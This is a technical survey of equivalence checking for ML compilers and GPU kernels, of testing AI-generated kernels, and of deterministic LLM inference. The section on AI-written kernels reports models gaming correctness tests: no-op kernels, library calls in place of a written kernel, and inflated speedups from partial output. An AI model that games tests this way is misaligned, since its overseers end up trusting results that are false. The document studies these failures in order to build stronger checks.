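*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents Emerge, which is designed to avoid handwritten rules. Emerge compares a model's implementation in Hugging Face Transformers with its implementation in vLLM, a system for serving language models. It runs both, looks for intermediate tensors whose values agree within a tolerance of 0.01, and proposes a rule that would explain the agreement. In GPT-2, for instance, it finds that the two frameworks use different operators for the same linear layer and that one stores the weights as the transpose of the other's.

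Emerge then checks each proposed rule before using it. An SMT solver can confirm some rules, such as one that relates two ways of splitting a tensor. For kernels that the solver can't analyse, including vLLM's fused attention, Emerge uses random tests. Its result for a whole model can therefore depend partly on these tests, which can miss rare inputs. Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 new problems that developers confirmed.

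### Comparing kernels symbolically

Even if a graph is right, the kernels that carry out its operations may be wrong. Dubey, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) introduced Volta in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* and describe it as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. It runs two kernels on symbols instead of numbers and tests whether the resulting formulas are equal. It also either proves that the order the threads run in can't change the answer or reports a data race, a conflict between threads that access the same memory without coordination. Volta compares one thread block (a group of cooperating threads) from each kernel, at fixed tensor sizes.

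*RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) extends this approach to whole kernels and sequences of kernels. The tool reads PTX, a low-level NVIDIA language that the CUDA C++ and Triton compilers both produce. A known bug in vLLM shows how it works. Rotary embeddings encode a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers. GPT-J pairs neighbours, so the vector (x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) has the pairs (x₀, x₁) and (x₂, x₃), but vLLM used a kernel that paired x₀ with x₂ and x₁ with x₃.

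1. Racer gives every input a symbol, including the cosine c and sine s of the rotation angle.
2. It steps through the PTX of both kernels. The first output is cx₀ − sx₁ in the correct kernel and cx₀ − sx₂ in the faulty one.
3. A computer algebra program simplifies the difference between them, which is s(x₁ − x₂) up to sign. If this were zero for every output, the kernels would be equivalent.
4. Racer puts in exact numbers. With s = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the difference is 1, which proves that the kernels differ.

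If neither the algebra nor exact numbers give an answer, Racer tries an SMT solver, which is better at finding boundary cases. For example, one kernel in the library attorch was wrong only when an input exactly equalled a threshold. If the solver fails too, Racer returns "unknown". It also does not analyse programs whose threads it can't put in a safe order.

Racer also uses symbols for uninitialised memory. A kernel in the Triton-distributed library added its result to a memory cell without first setting the cell to zero. If the cell happened to hold 0 during a test, the output was the correct sum, s. Racer represents the cell's old content as an unknown number c, so the output is s + c and the error is visible.

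Vu and Tan ran Racer on 2,408 kernels from 41 projects. For 1,698 kernels (70.5%), it proved at least one comparison and found no sign of a bug. It refused 499, reached no decision on 14 before the time limit, and flagged 197 for closer inspection. The researchers identified 82 bugs, 76 of them new. Maintainers or independent contributors had confirmed 41 of the new ones when the paper appeared. People found six of the 82 by reading the code after Racer had returned "unknown".

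Tests with ordinary tolerances would miss some of these bugs. In the library FlagGems, an instance normalisation kernel had to recover a variance v from the stored value 1/√(v + ε), where ε is a small constant. The kernel added ε instead of subtracting it, so it got v + 2ε. With PyTorch's usual settings, ε is 0.00001 and each new variance has a weight of 0.1 in a running average, so the bug shifts that average by only 0.000002 in one update. For a variance near 1, assert_close allows an error of about 0.000011 in fp32. The error in the running average would level off at 2ε, rather than compound over millions of steps as Vu and Tan warn it could. An error of 2ε is harmless when v is 1, but it is serious when v is as small as ε.

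The researchers estimate that differential testing with unlimited inputs and an independent reference would expose 47 of the 82 bugs. Volta detected 9. These figures don't show what share of all kernel bugs each method finds, because the sample contains only bugs found in the study of Racer. A Racer proof also applies only to the tensor sizes and launch settings in the comparison. Checking a few small cases doesn't rule out a fault in a larger one. TensorRight's bound solves this problem for rewrite rules.

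### Derivative rules in JAX

Training also depends on rules for derivatives. As UW PLSE's *A Program whose Automatic Derivative is Wrong on All Inputs* (2026) explains, automatic differentiation goes through a program and adds a derivative for each assignment. For example, after y = x², it adds dy = 2x dx. If the rule were mistakenly stored as dy = x dx, the model's output would still be right, but the gradient would be half what it should be.

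The website *Bugs in JAX* lists faults in JAX's derivative rules that were identified using a model of JAX's basic operations. The model is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A bug counts as "found" if a short Python program reproduces it on a specific version of JAX, and as "proven" if a Lean theorem also shows, by a counterexample, that the rule is wrong. The website separately marks which bugs have been reported to JAX's developers and which have been fixed in a release.

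An AI system wrote the model, the proofs and the descriptions, and a warning on the site says that no person has proofread them and that they "may be false." Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from the model, but if JAX's rule was copied into Lean incorrectly, the theorem would not apply to JAX. The Python programs are more useful evidence for a JAX user because they run JAX itself, with its real floating-point arithmetic, and anyone can rerun them. Someone must still check that each program's expected answer is right.

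A list of bugs doesn't show that the rules missing from it are correct. TorchLean's *Autograd Proofs* instead describes a system that pairs each derivative rule with its own statement to prove.

### Exact numbers and rounded ones

Most of these tools treat floating-point numbers as if they were exact.

| Tool | What it compares | Sizes covered | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorRight | Two sides of a rewrite rule | Any rank and size | Exact integers and real numbers |
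| *Prism* | A tensor program and a faster version | The given program | Algebraic axioms, plus random tests of the kernels |
| Scalify | Single-device and distributed graphs | One compiled model | Algebraic rules without rounding |
| Emerge | Two frameworks' graphs for one model | One pair of graphs | Solver formulas for some rules, floating-point tests for others |
| Volta | One thread block from each of two kernels | Fixed sizes | Exact real numbers |
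| Racer | Two whole kernels or sequences of kernels | Fixed sizes and launch settings | Exact real numbers |

Fast kernels almost always add numbers in a different order from the reference, so a proof of bit-for-bit equality would fail for nearly every useful optimisation. Treating numbers as exact avoids this problem because the order then makes no difference. Any disagreement that remains is a real change to the formula, which is why the FlagGems error stands out, however small it is.

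Two kernels can be provably equal over the real numbers and still give very different answers in floating point. Dubey and colleagues' main example compares plain softmax with the version used in FlashAttention, which includes the usual step of subtracting the largest input. Volta correctly proves that the two are equal over the real numbers. But on the inputs (100, 0, 0, 0) in fp32, the plain version computes e¹⁰⁰, about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which is beyond fp32's largest number. The result becomes infinity, and dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN. The FlashAttention version computes e⁰ = 1 instead and returns the right probability for the first input, almost exactly 1.

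A compiler could therefore replace the safe softmax with the unsafe one and pass the check. It could also replace the sum of a softmax with 1, as torch.compile does, or store an intermediate result in fp16. As many as 27 of the 116 silent bugs in Li and colleagues' study of torch.compile involved rounding or precision, and proofs over the real numbers would miss most of them. Someone who relies on such a proof still needs to test the compiled code with large, small and nearly equal inputs, and compare the results with those of an fp64 run.

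### Parts of the compiler without a proof

Only nine of the 116 bugs in that study needed a particular sequence of operators, the kind of bug that proving a rewrite rule is most likely to prevent. Another 48 came from graph capture, the reuse of old graphs or in-place changes to shared memory. A rule checker such as TensorRight cannot describe these, because its language has no Python objects, guards or aliasing. XLA receives a finished graph, so proofs about its rules may cover a larger share of its bugs than these numbers suggest.

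Comparing two graphs doesn't reveal an error that both contain. Emerge, for example, gets its graphs from TorchDynamo. If TorchDynamo drops the same call from both versions of a model, the two graphs can still match.

Compilation also continues well past the last graph rewrite. In XLA, as Jain, Pardeshi and colleagues describe, fusion, tiling and the generation of loops and machine code all come later, and TensorRight covers none of these stages. A checker presented as early work at the programming-languages conference PLDI (2026) compares PyTorch and Triton kernels by reducing both to formulas for an SMT solver, but it too works at a higher level than the final code.

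Racer reads PTX, which is closer to the hardware, so it can detect a fault that the Triton compiler introduced when generating it. NVIDIA's ptxas then translates the PTX into machine code, and Lebar's fuzzer found many miscompilations in that step. A kernel can pass Racer and still be miscompiled by ptxas, so its final machine code has to be tested on the GPU.

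## Checking GPU kernels written by AI models

Language models now write and tune GPU kernels, which until recently came from compilers or a fairly small number of specialists. The usual benchmark is Stanford's KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that each require faster GPU code to compute the same thing as a given piece of PyTorch code. PyTorch's blog post *KernelAgent* reports that a system of cooperating AI agents produced correct kernels for all 250. In *AI as a Compiler*, Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) investigate whether a language model can replace the optimising back end that normally compiles Triton code.

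Most of the evidence that an AI-written kernel is correct comes from a test. The test results also help decide how to reward the model, which kernel to keep and what speedup to claim, according to *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026). A system that tries many kernels and keeps the fastest one that passes will tend to exploit whatever the test doesn't check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* lists some tricks that models have used. Some call an existing library instead of writing a kernel, or write a kernel and never call it. Others submit a kernel that does nothing, which can pass if the test reads memory that still holds the right answer.

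### What the standard test lets through

KernelBench tests each kernel on five random inputs of one shape and one number format, using allclose to compare its output with PyTorch's. The absolute and relative tolerances are set to the same value, which was originally 0.01. Newer code uses 0.0001 for fp32 and 0.01 for fp16 and bf16.

The absolute part of the tolerance can let wrong outputs pass when the correct values are small. One task applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers, so the average probability is about 0.0000025. An output of all zeros is off by about that much on average, well within the 0.01 that the bf16 test allows. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that an output of all zeros passes four of the first 60 tasks in bf16 and two in fp32.

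Two incorrect kernels in Agarwal and colleagues' results passed their test. One applied softmax separately to each block of 1,024 numbers, so its rows summed to 384 instead of 1. The researchers treated it as their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and had a measured speedup of 283 times. They looked into it only because no kernel could be that fast at a task limited by memory speed. Nobody had trained the model to exploit the test. The researchers now use three checks, any one of which catches both kernels. They measure the error relative to the size of the whole output, check how much of the output the kernel wrote, and test known properties such as softmax rows summing to 1.

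Adding more test inputs of the same kind hardly helps. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the KernelAudit team, ran several kinds of test on 838 published CUDA kernels. Five random inputs flagged 177 of them, while 32 random inputs flagged 179 and took about 52 more hours of GPU time. Boundary values, such as zeros and very large numbers, flagged 309. In one case, the original code computed a relu without changing its input, but the replacement overwrote the input's negative numbers, which no number of non-negative test inputs would reveal.

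Testing a single shape hides other bugs. A kernel usually handles a row in blocks whose size is a power of two, so a row of three numbers leaves one place unused in a block of four. Softmax has to treat the unused place as minus infinity, which adds nothing to the sum because e^(−∞) = 0. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted a bug that fills the place with 0 instead. For the row (0, 0, 0), the right answer is 1/3 for each number, but the faulty kernel gives 1/4 because the extra place adds e⁰ = 1 to the sum. A row of 256 numbers leaves no place unused, so the bug has no effect. The faulty kernel passed all ten tests at regular sizes and failed six of ten at boundary sizes.

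Some of Sarkar's other results are less convincing. One is a GELU kernel that supposedly passes the standard test even though its outputs are twice the correct size. KernelBench would reject it on ordinary inputs, because when the correct output is 1, the kernel returns 2, and even the older tolerance allows a difference of only 0.03.

### Twelve checks on 2,638 accepted kernels

In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) applied a much harder test to kernels that an existing system had accepted. They took 3,134 Triton kernels from the public training data of Dr. Kernel, a system that generates kernels with language models. The data doesn't record whether each kernel was correct, so they treated a recorded speedup as a sign that it had passed. They dropped kernels with no floating-point input and those that failed because of the software setup,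 which left 2,638.

Ten of the twelve checks apply to these kernels. The other two, which cover gradients and hardware limits, don't apply because the data contains no gradients and lacks the compile-time information needed to check hardware limits.

| What the check covers | What the kernel must do | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| NaN and infinity | Return them exactly where the reference does | 34.2% |
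| Varied values | Handle zeros, 1,000,000, 0.000001 and long inputs | 23.6% |
| Other shapes | Work at new batch sizes, lengths and widths | 18.1% |
| Running total | Keep sums in fp32 when the inputs are fp16 | 13.8% |
| Order of addition | Stay within a calculated rounding bound | 13.7% |
| Number formats | Give correct results in fp32, fp16 and bf16 | 11.3% |
| Subnormal numbers | Treat the very smallest numbers as the reference does | 9.3% |
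| Difficult sums | Handle an input built to expose a bad order of addition | 5.3% |
| Repeatability | Return identical bytes in five runs | 4.9% |
| Device | Leave the output on the same device as the input | 1.8% |

Each rate covers only the kernels to which that check applied.

It takes a long sum to show why the precision of the running total matters. Just above 2,048, neighbouring fp16 numbers are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048. A kernel that adds up 4,096 ones in fp16, one at a time, therefore returns 2,048 instead of 4,096.

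For the order of addition, Shah and Shrestha calculate the tolerance from the length of the sum instead of picking a number. The bound is roughly

4 × ε × √N × scale

where ε is the gap just above 1 in the number format, N is how many numbers the kernel adds, and scale is the size of the values. For 1,024 numbers in fp32, this comes to 0.000015 times the scale. A sum four times as long gets twice the allowance.

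The repeatability check also tests for kernels that reuse their output memory. One matrix-multiplication kernel returned the same block of memory at every call. If a program kept the first result and called the kernel again, the second result would overwrite the first. The standard test missed this error because it compares each result immediately. Shah and Shrestha attribute the kernel's recorded 4.04x speedup to this memory reuse.

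At least one violation appeared in 62.1% of the kernels, and 39.5% would fail at any tolerance. These 1,043 kernels replaced NaN or infinity with a finite number, gave different answers on different runs, reused output memory, or crashed.

The 39.5% depends heavily on the check for NaN and infinity, which 868 of the 1,043 kernels failed. Without that check, the figure drops to 8.7%, and the 62.1% drops to 42.9%. A kernel can fail the check just by using the ordinary maximum instruction on NVIDIA GPUs, which returns 0 when given NaN and 0. A relu built from it therefore returns 0 for a NaN input, where PyTorch's relu returns NaN. This is a serious fault in training, where a NaN is often the first sign of a problem. It does no harm in a service whose tensors never contain NaN or infinity, so 8.7% is the fairer minimum there.

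Shah and Shrestha ran several controls to test whether their checks were too strict. The checks rejected all 19 kernels that they had broken on purpose and accepted the correct reference. Seven of Shah and Shrestha's own kernels also passed every check that applied, but they had used six of those kernels to set the tolerances. They also built a copy of KernelBench's test and compared it with the original code on 1,030 kernels, and the two agreed on 98.5% of them. The copy accepted 2,472 of the 2,638 kernels, and the twelve checks rejected 1,487 of the kernels it accepted. Only 14 kernels passed the twelve checks but failed the copy.

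They examined 31 of the disputed kernels by hand. Sixteen were plainly broken, including a normalisation kernel that returned NaN for an input of a million. Eight were wrong only if the tolerance was tight enough, and the other seven were out of scope. The audit's filters removed only one of the 31, so the 62.1% may still include some false alarms.

The rates also vary with the source of the kernels. Among 213 CUDA kernels from a collection by the company Sakana AI, 20.2% failed a check unrelated to number formats. Most of the failing kernels worked only at their original shape, and only one gave wrong values on varied inputs.

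### How much the tolerance matters

Tightening KernelBench's fp32 tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowered its acceptance rate on the 2,638 kernels from 93.7% to 84.6%. At the tighter tolerance, 1,263 kernels still passed KernelBench but failed the twelve checks.

A tight tolerance can also reject good kernels. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on KernelBench's simplest tasks and counted 99.0% of its kernels as correct at a tolerance of 0.001, but only 83.0% at 0.0001. The paper argues that the stricter setting mainly rejects kernels that compute long sums, which they may validly add in a different order from PyTorch. The stricter setting also raised the reported speedup from 0.90 to 1.25 times, because it removed many of the slow kernels from the average.

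KernelAudit sets a separate tolerance for each output. It runs the reference in fp32 and fp64 on the same input and sets the tolerance to four times the 99th percentile of the differences. If the relative tolerance would exceed 0.001, it neither passes nor fails the kernel. When a kernel appears to use a library for its main computation, KernelAudit tests this by replacing the library's result with noise and checking whether the final output changes.

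*KernelAudit* is so cautious that it approved a kernel for only 62 of 232 tasks (26.7%). One of those kernels was unsafe and another was not reviewed. Six existing tests approved kernels for 40.1 to 90.5% of the tasks, but 15.1 to 40.5% of the kernels they approved were unsafe.

Testing a kernel on its own doesn't show how its errors will affect a whole model. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, put 1,160 published kernels into 13 real models at three precisions. At least one of the model's outputs changed in 55.28% of 2,739 evaluations. Accuracy usually changed very little, but in 11 evaluations it fell by more than 50%. In the worst case, Gemma-4-E4B's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU dropped from 67.0% to 5.5%. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the model had probably stopped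 producing usable answers.

Wang and colleagues also added errors of a chosen size to individual operations, in 6,928 further evaluations. In Gemma-4-12B running in fp16, errors in the normalisation after attention changed the output for 73.6% of MMLU inputs. Errors of the same size in the last layer, which produces the logits, changed no outputs. Errors in the normalisation pass through all the later layers and can grow, whereas an error in the logits changes the answer only if the top two answers are nearly tied. A single tolerance for every kernel will therefore be too loose for some positions in a model and needlessly strict for others.

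### A dropped term that random inputs miss

RMSNorm, a normalisation used in many language models, divides each row by its root mean square:

y = x / √(m + ε)

Here m is the mean of the squared inputs and ε is a small constant, such as 0.00001, that prevents division by zero. Suppose a generated kernel leaves out ε. The table compares the first output of each row in fp32.

| Input row | Correct | Without ε | KernelBench allows |
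|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2, 0.5, 1.5) | 0.730295 | 0.730297 | 0.00017 |
| (0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001) | 0.302 | 1.000 | 0.0002 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | NaN | No NaN |

The first row passes easily. The error can exceed the tolerance only if m is below 0.05. In a row of 1,024 random numbers with standard deviation 1, m is almost always between 0.8 and 1.2, so testing with such rows is very unlikely to reveal the fault. Very large inputs don't reveal it either, because they make ε matter even less. A row of zeros does reveal it, and such rows can occur in practice when a program pads a batch.

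Structured inputs often expose faults that random inputs miss. *KernelMutate* made small changes to working kernels and confirmed that 616 of these changes affected the results. Testing with up to five random inputs exposed 539 of them. Of the 77 missed, structured inputs exposed 69 and further random inputs exposed only five.

The same study found a published replacement that made the opposite change, adding 10⁻¹² before taking the square root where the original code added nothing. On extremely small inputs, the two versions return infinity in different places. The replacement is arguably safer, but it doesn't compute the formula the task specified.

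### An acceptance procedure and its cost

The GPU times below are averages per kernel, calculated from the totals that the KernelMutate researchers recorded for their 838 kernels.

1. Write down what the kernel must do: which shapes and formats it will meet, whether it must pass on NaN, whether it may change its inputs, and which library calls it may make. This takes an engineer's time but no GPU time.
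2. Compare the kernel with the reference on five random inputs, which takes about 90 seconds. Set the same random seed just before creating each model. Agarwal and colleagues once forgot to, and three correct convolutions appeared to have errors of 140% because the two models had different weights.
3. Reuse those outputs to check the relative error, how much of the output the kernel wrote, and any property that must hold. This costs almost nothing.
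4. Try zeros, very small and very large values, and awkward shapes. A set of 32 boundary inputs takes about seven minutes, and each extra shape needs at least one more run.
5. Run one input five times and compare the bytes. Keep the first result and check that the later calls haven't altered it. This needs only five runs.
6. Test fp16 and bf16 if the kernel has to support them. The average was under 90 seconds, but only because most kernels failed almost immediately, usually by refusing to run.
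7. Run Compute Sanitizer, NVIDIA's tool for finding memory errors and conflicts between threads. This takes a little over five minutes, and it flagged 50 of the 838 kernels.
8. Put the kernel into the full model, then compare logits and task accuracy. The cost is that of running the model's usual evaluation twice.

Steps 2 to 7 take roughly 15 minutes in total per kernel. A kernel that passes every step takes longer, because the recorded times stop at the first failure.

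A kernel that fails step 4 may still be correct, so the failure should be investigated before the kernel is discarded. Tests with random inputs flagged none of 16 kernels known to be correct, but tests with boundary values flagged seven. The study's full set of tests also flagged seven, all on fp32 numbers close to overflow. Step 1 should include checking whether such numbers can occur in the real model.

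*LARK* (2026) points out that even the stricter tests cover only the inputs someone tried. A kernel that will run at only a few fixed sizes is therefore also worth checking with Vu and Tan's Racer.

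## Keeping outputs stable while serving a model

The same prompt can produce different texts even under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token. The best-known measurement is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article Horace He wrote for Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. The lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

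### Why other people's requests matter

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the unpredictable order in which GPU threads finish is not the main reason a served model's outputs vary, although it is the usual explanation. If each thread adds its result to a shared total as it finishes, the order of the additions varies from run to run, and so does the rounding. The lab accepts that this can happen, but a language model's forward pass normally has no shared totals of this kind, because kernels can combine partial sums in a fixed order with little loss of speed. When the lab repeated one bf16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got the same bits every time.

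The batch size does vary, because a server processes many users' requests together, and they arrive and finish at different times. Kernels divide up their work according to the shape of the input, so a different batch size can change the order of additions. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds up the four numbers in each row, on a GPU with two processors. With four rows, each processor takes whole rows and adds from left to right. With one row, the second processor would be idle, so the kernel gives each processor half the row and then adds the two sums.

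Suppose the row is 20, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and the kernel rounds to bf16 after every addition. Near 20, bf16 numbers are 0.125 apart.

| Addition | Four rows: left to right | One row: in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20 + 0.05 → 20 | 20 + 0.05 → 20 |
| Second | 20 + 0.05 → 20 | 0.05 + 0.05 → 0.1 |
| Third | 20 + 0.05 → 20 | 20 + 0.1 → 20.125 |

The exact sum is 20.15. Real kernels usually keep the running total in fp32, so their sums differ far less, but a tiny difference can still change which way the final result rounds in bf16.

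The server as a whole can therefore be deterministic, in that the same set of requests in the same batches gives the same outputs. A single user can't control the other requests, so to that user the output looks random. The missing property is batch invariance. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) defines it for a kernel K. If the same request is at position i in batch B and at position j in batch B′, then

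K(B)ᵢ = K(B′)ⱼ

must hold bit for bit. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 of its Feynman texts were identical.

Outputs can vary even when the batch size is constant. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, running on an H100 with one request at a time, produced different texts from the same prompt. At the 280th token, one logit had moved from 24.625 to 24.5, a single bf16 step, and two candidate tokens swapped ranks. The variation stopped when the researchers turned off the attention kernel from NVIDIA's cuDNN library. They didn't establish what happened inside that kernel, so thread order remains a possible cause. Before attributing varying outputs to server load, an operator should check that the same batch gives the same result twice.

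Rounding seldom changes a token, but one change can alter the rest of the text because each new token depends on the ones before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then sent them again under normal batching. The two texts typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some pairs matched for all 512. After the first mismatch, most pairs disagreed again almost immediately.

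### What has to stay fixed

Operations that treat each number separately are normally batch-invariant already, so the work lies in the reductions.

A normalisation kernel adds up the squares of the values in each row. The simplest fix is to give each row to a single processor, whatever the batch size. With small batches, this leaves some processors idle, whereas a faster kernel would split the rows among them. Gond and colleagues found Thinking Machines Lab's version up to 50% slower than the standard kernel in SGLang, a widely used open-source serving system. The slowdown hardly matters, because normalisation takes so little of the total time. In Zhao and colleagues' measurements on Qwen3-235B, it added 0.20 milliseconds to the time for generating one token per request.

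Matrix multiplication slows down much more when made batch-invariant. A kernel usually cuts the output into tiles and gives each tile to one processor. With tiles of 128 × 128, a 1,024 × 1,024 output has only 64 tiles, too few to occupy all 114 processors on the H100 that Gond and colleagues used. Fast kernels therefore split each sum among several processors, a technique called split-K. For small batches they may also use different hardware instructions, which can add numbers in a different order. A batch-invariant kernel uses one tile size and one instruction for every batch and never splits the sum. Thinking Machines Lab put the performance loss at about 20% compared with NVIDIA's cuBLAS. Gond and colleagues tested the same kernels on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found their peak speed 63% lower. Zhao and colleagues found that each of the model's four groups of matrix multiplications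 added between 8.6 and 19.2 milliseconds.

Some of that loss comes from unoptimised code. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for training and inference, and reports that the matrix kernels match or beat split-K in most major cases.

Attention is the hardest of the three because it also adds over all the earlier tokens. The server keeps those tokens' keys and values (the vectors that attention reads) in a cache. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If it handles the cached and new tokens separately, it uses three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens are new, it uses only four blocks and groups the additions differently. Writing the new keys and values into the cache before attention starts removes this difference.

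With long texts, one processor would take too long to go through the whole cache, so kernels usually divide the cache into enough equal parts to keep the GPU busy. For example, they might divide 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250. A batch-invariant kernel instead uses a fixed part size, such as 256 tokens, which divides the same 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and a last part of 232.

The server must also split prompts at these boundaries. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* gives an example with parts of 2,048 tokens, in which SGLang reads prompts in chunks of up to 8,192 tokens. If two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive together, the first chunk holds all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, so the second is cut 144 tokens into a part. If the first prompt had a different length, the cut would fall somewhere else. SGLang's deterministic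 mode cuts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens.

A model that runs on several GPUs also has to add up their partial results in a fixed order. Even then, its outputs can change if the server chooses between kernels according to the batch. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) show that two batch-invariant kernels for the same operation can give different results. Two tile widths for one attention kernel gave different values for 31 of 32 token log-probabilities, while 18 configurations of another kernel agreed exactly. The researchers couldn't tell from the source code which configurations would agree, so they had to measure.

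### What stability costs

Thinking Machines Lab's first deterministic version of vLLM took 55 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts with Qwen3-8B, compared with 26 seconds for standard vLLM. A better attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds. SGLang's deterministic mode was 34% slower than normal on average with its two faster attention backends. Both systems apply their deterministic kernels to the whole batch, so one request that needs a deterministic answer can slow down all the others. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests on SGLang at a total of 931 tokens per second. The total fell to 415 when one request needed a deterministic answer.

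Their own system, LLM-42, avoids this by checking tokens after generating them. It relies on a weaker property that most standard kernels already have: a row gets the same result anywhere in the batch, provided the batch's shape stays the same. With a checking window of four tokens, it works like this:

1. The server computes the first token, T0, in a repeatable way and generates the next three with its normal fast kernels.
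2. It feeds all four tokens through the model again in a batch of fixed shape, which gives its own versions of T1, T2 and T3, plus a new token, T4.
3. If the three fast tokens match, the server accepts them and T4.
4. If only T1 matches, the server keeps T1 and the checked version of T2, discards the rest and continues from there.

The server also replaces the cached keys and values with those from the check, since small differences in them could affect later tokens. Requests that don't need a repeatable answer skip the check. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second.

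Larger windows make the check more efficient per token but waste more work when it fails. LLM-42 recomputed 6.8% of tokens with a window of 32 and 46.4% with a window of 256, so it checks small windows from several requests together.

Later tests are less favourable. Xin and colleagues moved LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang, in which deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast as in the version LLM-42 was built on. They served Llama-3.1-8B on one H100 at 12 to 18 requests per second.

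| Method | Median latency compared with standard SGLang |
|---|---|
| Detent, every request deterministic | 3.5–5.1% higher |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 39–49% higher |
| LLM-42, 2% of requests deterministic | About 20–26% higher |
| LLM-42, every request deterministic | About 4.1–5.4 times as high |

Xin and colleagues built Detent themselves, but their version of LLM-42 performed within 1.1% of the original in an online check. Zhao and colleagues, who built another competitor to LLM-42, also found it slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode when every request had to be deterministic. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only some of its parts, LLM-42 discarded 45% of the tokens it generated. A tiny rounding difference may send a token through different parts of such a model, which would change the result much more than rounding alone.

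Detent keeps the fast kernels that are already batch-invariant and fixes the settings that would otherwise change with the batch. On two larger models, its median latency per token averaged 8 to 11% above standard mode. The deterministic modes took 1.6 to 10.3 times as long as standard mode, though the worst figures come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. Detent's settings have to suit the traffic, and one test took 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for a different workload. Retuning can also change the outputs, so an operator who wants to reproduce an old answer needs to keep the old settings.

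CoRun, Zhao and colleagues' system, also relies on fixed shapes. It processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to 256 requests during generation. Its throughput was 15 to 324% higher than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. But with only one active request, padding the batch to more than 64 requests made CoRun slower than that mode, so it suits large offline evaluations better than a chat service with little traffic.

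Higher precision makes swaps between nearly tied tokens rarer, but the order of additions can still vary. According to Zhao and colleagues, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that higher-precision accumulation reduces but doesn't eliminate the variation. Keeping the weights and the cache in fp32 doubles the memory they need. Higher precision may still help when outputs must agree across different types of GPU, which batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee.

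### Support in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the official documentation page, still described the feature as beta in November 2026. Users turn it on by setting VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1. vLLM originally supported only NVIDIA's H100, H200 and B-series GPUs, but the mode now also works on older NVIDIA cards from the A100 onwards, several AMD Instinct GPUs and some Intel ones. The page lists the models that developers have tested, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss.

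By default, the mode runs bf16 models without torch.compile on recent NVIDIA GPUs for which vLLM has tuned settings for bf16 matrix multiplications. An auditor who turns it on to get repeatable test results may be testing an uncompiled model while users get the compiled one.

SGLang's option for deterministic inference is `--enable-deterministic-inference`. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists six attention backends that support it. One of them, FlashInfer, can't reuse cached prompts in this mode.

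Independent tests show that support depends on the model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared logits bit for bit while changing the batch, how the server split the prompt, and its use of the cache. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode matched in all 784 comparisons. SGLang's mode did too with the FlashAttention 3 backend, but with the Triton backend it almost always gave different logits for a token during generation than for the same token as part of a prompt. On Gemma3-4B, both systems' modes had mismatches in every category. With FlashAttention 3, vLLM's mode matched in 193 of the 296 comparisons that changed only the batch. Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models.

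Operators should test their own model by running the same requests alone and in batches of different sizes, with an empty cache and a full one, and comparing the log-probabilities as well as the text.

### Whether the variation is worth removing

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* against making deterministic inference the default. They say that a language model defines a probability for every possible answer, and that a single fixed answer hides most of that information. A fixed answer can also make a model look more reliable than it is, because rare but dangerous answers appear only when testers draw many samples. Some reasoning methods also depend on comparing different attempts.

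These are good reasons to sample, but they aren't reasons to avoid batch-invariant kernels, which work with both sampling and greedy decoding. SGLang accepts a seed with each request and uses it to generate the random choices. A tester can draw 100 different answers with 100 seeds and later reproduce any of them. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish deliberate sampling from variation caused by the system.

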